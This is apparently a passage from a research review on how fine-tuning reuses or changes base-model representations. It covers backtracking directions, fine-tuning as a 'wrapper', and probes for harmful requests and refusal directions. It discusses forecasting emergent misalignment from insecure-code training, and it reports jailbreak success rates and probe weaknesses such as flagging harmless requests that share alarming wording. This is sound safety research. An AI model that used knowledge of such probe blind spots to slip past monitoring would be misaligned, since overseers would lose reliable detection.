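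None of the 150 directions stands for a trait, so this is not a test of concept probes. Together the directions summarise a question's content and wording, and the regression may have learned which kinds of question tend to get harmful answers. Squaring the projections also discards their sign, so an activation and its opposite would give the same prediction. Most importantly, the regression was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. It can predict scores on new questions, but it cannot predict before training whether a dataset will make the model misaligned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that properties of the training data must also matter, since different datasets affected different questions.

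Nadaf found a similar limit when forecasting from the training data. He measured how the first step of fine-tuning would change the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one on each group of questions. This predicted later changes in that preference, up to 375 steps into training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But the measure was worse at identifying which datasets were dangerous. The first steps on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material gave almost identical rankings of the questions, with a correlation of 0.99. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data pushed the preference further towards misaligned answers than insecure code did.

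## The backtracking direction in a distilled reasoning model

The persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B's base model could steer both that model and its post-trained successor. By contrast, Ward and colleagues found a base-model direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack but doesn't have this effect when added to the base model itself.

Backtracking means interrupting a line of reasoning to check or revise it, often with the word "wait". It usually leaves the answer unchanged. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) sampled reasoning traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average before it stopped.

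### Finding the direction

Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces from a much larger model. They gave the reasoning model 300 problems, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran both models on the same traces and computed a direction for each:

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation at comparable positions overall)

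The activations came from layer 10 of 32, between 13 and 8 tokens before the model backtracked. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. Directions from this window steered better than directions from the backtracking itself.

The two models' directions were about 42° apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so about 55% (0.74²) of each direction's squared length lies along the other.

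### Steering both models

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". The base model's direction raised this share in the reasoning model about as much as the reasoning model's own direction did, at moderate but not small strengths. Neither direction had any effect in the base model.

Counting "wait" somewhat overstates the effect in the reasoning model. GPT-4o classed 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest steering strength in this comparison. After also allowing for backtracking that the keyword missed, an apparent tenfold increase would be closer to eightfold.

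The count could also miss any backtracking that the base model expresses in other words. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Emergence to Control* that Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its reasoning on 0.6% of mathematics problems, sometimes with words such as "reconsider" instead of "wait". When they had it continue a reasoning model's trace from just before that model reflected, the rate rose to 18.6%, though the borrowed text may have led it to imitate the reasoning model's style. They also steered the larger Qwen2.5-7B with a reflection direction, which raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of its answers. This result is a reason not to generalize from the null result in Llama, although higher accuracy and longer answers do not show that the model backtracked more.

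### Controls against a token-level explanation

Ward and colleagues tested whether the direction simply makes the word "wait" more likely. They multiplied the direction by the output layer's weights, a technique called the logit lens, and averaged the resulting scores for tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base direction from layer 10 had no significant positive score. Directions from later layers promoted these tokens but steered less effectively.

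The logit lens skips the layers in between, so this result excludes only a direct push towards the words. The steering results also count against a direct push, because it should have produced "wait" in the base model too, provided that fine-tuning left the output layer largely unchanged.

The direction also outperformed five other interventions, including adding the average activation, enlarging the existing activations and adding directions for other kinds of reasoning step. But random noise also made "wait" more common while the text stayed coherent, so part of the steering effect may be a general response to disturbed activations.

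Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. That concept could be confidence. Cheng and colleagues asked their reasoning models to rate their confidence in each proposed answer, then used the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. Subtracting this direction at the end of a proposed answer raised the probability of a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points.

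A direction computed from backtracking worked about as well as the confidence direction, though the average cosine between them was only 0.03. Two almost perpendicular directions can evidently control the same behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not test base models, so their experiment cannot show that the direction in Llama-3.1-8B represents confidence.

### An old direction with a new effect

If the tendency to backtrack depends on g·a, where a is the activation along the direction and g is how strongly later layers respond to it, then g is about zero in base Llama and positive in the reasoning model. This is technically amplification, in the sense that the direction's effect on the output increased, but the base model had no measurable effect to amplify. Fine-tuning reused the direction for a new behaviour, whereas the trait directions already controlled their traits in the base model.

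Probing Llama-3.1-8B could have shown that its activations contain a signal related to backtracking and roughly where that signal would lie after fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning would connect the signal to "wait". Steering the base model would have been misleading, because it would have had no effect and so suggested that the direction was irrelevant. The training traces contain many examples of backtracking and would have predicted the fine-tuned model's behaviour better.

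When Ward and colleagues used the base model's direction as a probe on the reasoning model, it was active across much of the text and did not cleanly track backtracking. Sometimes the model backtracked when the direction was inactive. They suspect it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. A forecaster who required high probe accuracy would probably have rejected this direction.

The experiment was also not a forecast, because Ward and colleagues needed the fine-tuned model's traces to find the direction. A forecaster could have used traces from DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that supplied the training data, but nobody has tested whether those traces would give the same direction.

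A signal that precedes backtracking does not show that a base model can backtrack, let alone find and correct a mistake. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the result to imply that base models already have certain reasoning abilities.

### New features that read old representations

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) looked for the new connection in another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They replaced its MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, with those of its base model. They then trained a small network alongside each MLP to reproduce the changes made by fine-tuning.

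These networks had about 229,000 features. Hesitation depended on 5,623 of them, which either promoted words such as "wait" or responded to the formatting of the prompt. Removing them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved answer length. Adding only these features to the model with the base MLPs restored the full rate.

In one example, the model correctly calculated an answer of 70 and then wrote "Wait". The features that promoted this word drew mostly on representations from the base model. They received no meaningful input from the number 70 or from any new feature that checked the answer. This supports the idea that fine-tuning attached a new output to old representations. However, Hu and colleagues took attention from the reasoning model, so the method does not explain changes to it.

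Reuse is probably only part of the explanation. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) compared the two Llama models that Ward and colleagues used, with a single set of features learned from both. Many of the 100 features that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait" were common to both models, but others appeared only in the reasoning model. They warn that this method sometimes misclassifies shared features as belonging to only one model.

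### Wrappers around existing capabilities

In earlier work on much smaller models, Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning usually leaves a relevant capability intact and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses it. The evidence comes from the counting experiments in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter "b". In some training sets, each string always had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could keep counting "a" and learn only a wrapper that adds one.

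After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and made it worse at counting "b". A linear probe could still read the count of "a" from the intermediate layers, and did worse only when "b" had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was higher. A probe can therefore detect a capability that no longer shows in the model's answers after fine-tuning. The claim that the capability survived depends partly on how "capability" is defined, though, because Jain and colleagues count anything that a linear layer can read correctly as a capability.

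Jain and colleagues used models trained on children's stories to test a capability that was missing altogether. Some models were pretrained on stories with plot twists, and further training then suppressed the twists. A control model was pretrained on stories without twists. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for the control and two of the suppressed models, which started at the same level.

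| Model | Before training | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models wrote equally few twists at the start, but probes could still recover much of the information about twists from the suppressed models. Those models also learned faster, as the forecast predicts, and their initial behaviour would not have revealed this difference. However, nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. The control still wrote as many twists eventually, so the missing capability delayed the behaviour but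 did not prevent it.

The wrapper account fits backtracking only loosely. The counting models already had a working procedure, and the wrapper changed the procedure's result. Ward and colleagues found a signal in Llama that fine-tuning could use, but no procedure for backtracking.

### A stronger circuit for tracking objects

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task that the base model could already do. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%.

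They identified 72 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that could do the task in the base model without the other heads, then tested the same heads in the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | All heads | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| Fully fine-tuned on arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

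The heads also kept their roles, with some locating the right object by its position in the list and others fetching its name. Copying the outputs of the name-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that model's level, which shows that the base model could use the improved representations without further training.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism, though the original 72 heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. When they searched the arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included almost all the original ones. The added heads performed the same functions, so fine-tuning appears to have expanded the mechanism as well as strengthened it. This result is a clearer case of amplification than backtracking is, because both the mechanism and the behaviour existed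 before fine-tuning.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Whether reasoning models reuse mechanisms from their base models seems to depend on how they were trained. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the behavior of reasoning models by steering their base models. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, a classifier derived from the reasoning model selected a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They then added a vector for that type to the base model's activations.

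Steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four distilled models. For Ward and colleagues' pair of Llama models, it recovered between −5.5% and 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. Differences between base models cannot fully explain the contrast, because it also appeared between two models that were both built on Qwen2.5-32B. Steering recovered 49% to 94% of the gap for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 13% to 32% for the distilled one.

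Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. They acknowledge that the low scores could mean their method failed to find suitable vectors. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report a similar contrast in attention heads. Distillation kept about two-thirds of the base model's active heads active and activated many new ones, while reinforcement learning activated relatively few. Their evidence that the new heads affect performance is weaker. Disabling some of them in a small distilled model reduced its score on a 30-problem mathematics test from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, and in a larger model the score rose.

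For reinforcement learning, the base model's behaviour may be more informative than a probe. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that the base model Qwen-2.5-3B backtracked more than Llama-3.2-3B and improved much more under reinforcement learning. It proposes that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in the model's own successful answers. Distillation avoids this limit because the training text supplies the examples. A direction that never produces backtracking in the base model could therefore be useful in distillation but not in reinforcement learning, where there would be no backtracking to reward.

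Supplying examples may still not be enough to teach a model to correct errors. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports that a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions did not learn to do so in post-training unless full fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining.

A forecaster also has to check that a behaviour is really absent from the base model. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can make the model reason nearly as well as the version trained by reinforcement learning. Which tokens work depends on associations in the training data, so a test with a single prompt could easily miss the behaviour.

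## Probes for harmful requests moved from base models to their successors

Ward and colleagues needed the fine-tuned model's traces to find a backtracking direction in the base model. Tsatsos instead trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it, without retraining, to two successors of that model. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples. The other was the chat model that the base model's developer released.

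The forecast applies more clearly to the chat models, because developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests, whereas distillation mainly taught the other models to reason.

### The same probe on a changed model

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each with safe and unsafe prompts of a similar kind, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The table also shows how far the safety direction, which is the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts, rotated in each successor.

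| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled model | Rotation | AUC on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Somewhat larger losses are still possible. The confidence intervals for the distilled models extend as low as −0.045, and they are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data. However, the AUC also changed little, by −0.015 to +0.053, on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark not used to train the probes.

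The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002 on the checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning, but those models had barely changed from their base models.

Tsatsos also measured the rotation of 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction rotated more than all 35 group splits, and in the fourth, less. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in all four models. Distillation seems to rotate many directions by about this much, so the angle is weak evidence of what it did to harmfulness in particular.

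### Why the rotation costs so little

If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, a rotation of 35.1° leaves the probe with 82% of the separation between them. When the line between the clouds' centres rotates by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the distance between the centres along that direction is multiplied by cos θ, which is 0.82 for 35.1°, and the spread stays the same.

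The loss looks even smaller when measured by AUC. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model reached an AUC of 0.930. A probe with 82% of that separation would have an AUC of 0.886, which is 0.022 below the old probe's 0.908 on the base model. The difference is small partly because the two classes were easier to separate in the distilled model than in the base model.

In the distilled models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 that this calculation predicts from rotation alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score.

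The earlier example shows how this can happen. The means of the two classes differ by (2,0), and scatter along the diagonal puts the probe's weights close to (1,−1). Suppose fine-tuning changes the difference between the means to (4,2), which rotates it by 27°. The old probe's scores still differ by 2 between the classes, because the added (2,2) is at right angles to (1,−1). A new probe would gain little from the addition, because (2,2) lies along the diagonal, where the points scatter most. The old probe therefore separates the classes almost as well as a new one would.

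The evidence that real probes exceed the prediction is weak. It comes from four distilled models (p = 0.035), and in the chat models the differences from cos θ range from −0.07 to +0.08 with no consistent pattern. The main finding doesn't depend on this result, because a loss of 14% to 18% of the separation would still leave a useful probe.

### Harmfulness or alarming language

A probe might also transfer because it detects something simpler than harmfulness, such as the prompt's wording. The wording is the same for both models, so the probe could keep working even if fine-tuning completely changed how the model represents harm.

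Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that used only the prompt text. On XSTest, the best text classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the same classifier reached 0.640 and the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, so their advantage ranged from 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.20.

The OR-Bench prompts consisted of 655 toxic requests and 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos added 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and 0% to 3% of the ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the share of these benign requests flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. AUC does not detect this kind of change because it uses no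 threshold.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what such probes detect. They trained each probe to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases often exceeded 95%.

GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content while keeping the form of each request, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the ones tested. Trigger words also caused false positives, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Unlike the data used to train probes on XSTest, these probes' training data included no harmless requests with the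 same phrasing or alarming words as harmful ones, so training did little to discourage reliance on either cue.

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. The threshold did not carry over to these sets, but because they contained no harmless requests, the result doesn't show whether the probes could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, even though the probes still ranked those prompts better than chance.

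Wang and colleagues trained separate probes on base and instruction-tuned models and got similarly poor results from both. When asked directly, the tuned models identified harmful requests with at least 96% accuracy, so the probes had missed information that the models could use.

### Features that change while directions remain usable

Even when a probe transfers, fine-tuning may have changed much of the representation around its direction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Reconstruction was only about 7% to 8% worse for the chat models on chat text than for the base models on ordinary text. Switching to chat text accounted for about five percentage points of that difference, and switching models for two or three.

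However, the base and chat models often activated different features for the same token. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Of the features active in either model on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the existing features but changes when they are active. The overlap is probably higher on the other tokens, where the two models' activations were more similar.

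Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 1B. After separate fine-tuning on four tasks, the model's activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals. The similarity between their sparse-autoencoder features fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on entailment. In the same layer, training on refusals gave similarities of 0.980 for activations and 0.707 for features. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning changes a base model.

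The cosine between whole activations can stay high even when one concept reverses completely. If an activation changes from (10,1) to (10,−1), its second coordinate changes sign, but the cosine is still 0.98 because the first coordinate is much larger. The feature cosine can instead exaggerate change, because these autoencoders set a feature to zero below a threshold, so a small shift can turn it off. Neither measure can replace a test of the specific direction in the forecast.

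### Refusal does not follow from harmfulness

Galichin and colleagues also looked for the features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked the base autoencoder's features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. Only 5 features were in the top 64 of both rankings. The researchers combined each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and tested both approximations in that model.

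| Source of the ranking | Safety score after removing the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | about 0.1 | about 50% |
| Base model | about 0.7 | under 5% |

The safety score, the share of answers to harmful requests that another model judged safe, was 1.0 before the intervention. The base model's dictionary already contained the features needed to control refusal, but a forecaster who chose the features that responded most to harmful prompts before fine-tuning would have chosen mostly the wrong ones.

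In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared truthfulness and refusal directions in base models and their post-trained successors, and found a similar failure for refusal. The truthfulness directions were very similar, and the base model's direction could still steer the post-trained model. The refusal directions differed, and the base model's direction had little effect in the post-trained model, although the post-trained model's direction worked in the base model. One possible reason is that a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts in a base model mostly represents harmfulness, and post-training connects refusal to a partly different direction.

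The training method affects where that connection forms. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether a request is harmful, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Attacks that obtained a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused |
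|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |

A probe on the base model gives the same score whichever fine-tuning method follows, so it could not have predicted these differences. The component with the largest effect on refusal also differed. It was an attention head after supervised fine-tuning and an MLP in the last layer after training with reasoning. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled because ORPO training used different prompts.

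In all three base models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and training with reasoning produced the most distinctive direction. A probe for harmful requests might still have worked, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, for example, the cosine between the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO fell to 0.72, an angle of 44°. Tsatsos's probes still worked after rotations not much smaller than that.

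### Other failures of transfer

How well a probe transfers can also depend on the layer. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied an image model before and after fine-tuning it to recognise individual gorillas. Probes trained separately on each version predicted an animal's sex about equally well, but the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Probes trained on the original model worked well on the fine-tuned one through most layers but did worse near the output.

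The fine-tuned model used information about the gorilla's sex. Steering along its own sex direction in a middle layer made 24% of images match a gorilla of the opposite sex instead of the same sex, compared with less than 4% for random directions. It would have been right to forecast that the model would use this information, but the forecast that it would do so along the same direction as the base model would have held only in some layers.

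How well a probe transfers also depends on the concept being probed. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that probes trained on base models sometimes transferred to instruction-tuned models, but did much worse for political figures and synthetic names.

A probe can fail to transfer even if the model did not relearn the concept from scratch during fine-tuning. Leask and Al Moubayed report that poor transfer is in some cases partly due to simple transformations of the representation space. For example, if fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, a probe trained on the base model could fail even though the relations between activations were unchanged. Undoing the rotation would make the probe work again.

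### Measuring amplification

Successful transfer shows that the old direction still separates the classes. It does not show that fine-tuning widened the separation, which requires comparing the same probe's scores before and after:

amplification = [w·(μ′⁺ − μ′⁻)/σ′] / [w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻)/σ]

The weights w come from the base model and stay fixed. μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts, σ is the spread of the probe's scores within each class, and the primes mark the fine-tuned model. A value above 1 means the classes are further apart along w after fine-tuning, relative to their spread.

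Tsatsos did not report this ratio, but we can estimate it from the average AUCs on XSTest if we assume the scores are Gaussian. The next table shows the change in separation compared with the old probe on the base model.

| Base model | Distilled: old probe | Distilled: new probe | Chat: old probe | Chat: new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1% | +1% | −3% | +10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% | +11% | +8% | +22% |
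| Qwen2.5-14B | +2% | +12% | +13% | +30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +6% | +16% | +4% | +10% |

The new probes improved in all eight cases, but the old ones showed little amplification. The largest increase was 13%, in the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the only case where the confidence interval for the change in AUC excluded zero. Even there, the old probe gained less than half as much as the new one.

On OR-Bench, the same calculation for the old probes gives increases of 5% to 30% on the chat models and changes of −6% to +27% on the distilled models. The consistent gains on the chat models match the forecast if those models' training depended on harmfulness. But they are weak evidence for amplification, because the probes partly respond to alarming language and there is no comparison with unrelated directions. Fine-tuning may have widened the separation along those directions just as much, in which case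 the gain would not be specific to harmfulness.

The ratio would also miss a doubling of both the gap and the spread. It would stay the same, even though later layers would receive a difference twice as large. A researcher should therefore also report the gap itself. Nguyen and colleagues divide the gap by the average length of the activations, so that a general increase in activation size doesn't count as amplification. But they measure it along each model's own refusal direction, and a test of the forecast should use the base model's direction.

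A researcher could test whether the direction has a larger effect on the fine-tuned model's output than on the base model's by adding it to both, scaled to the size of each model's activations, and comparing how much their refusal rates change. Removing the direction would test whether a model's ordinary refusals depend on it. Tsatsos did not measure the models' behaviour, so these probes could have transferred equally well whether or not fine-tuning changed how the models use the direction.

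Both interventions need a check for general damage. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their supervised Llama model towards refusal at moderate strength, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. In another test, strongly steering a single attention head made the model repeat one word, and a phrase-matching refusal detector might have counted that as a refusal.
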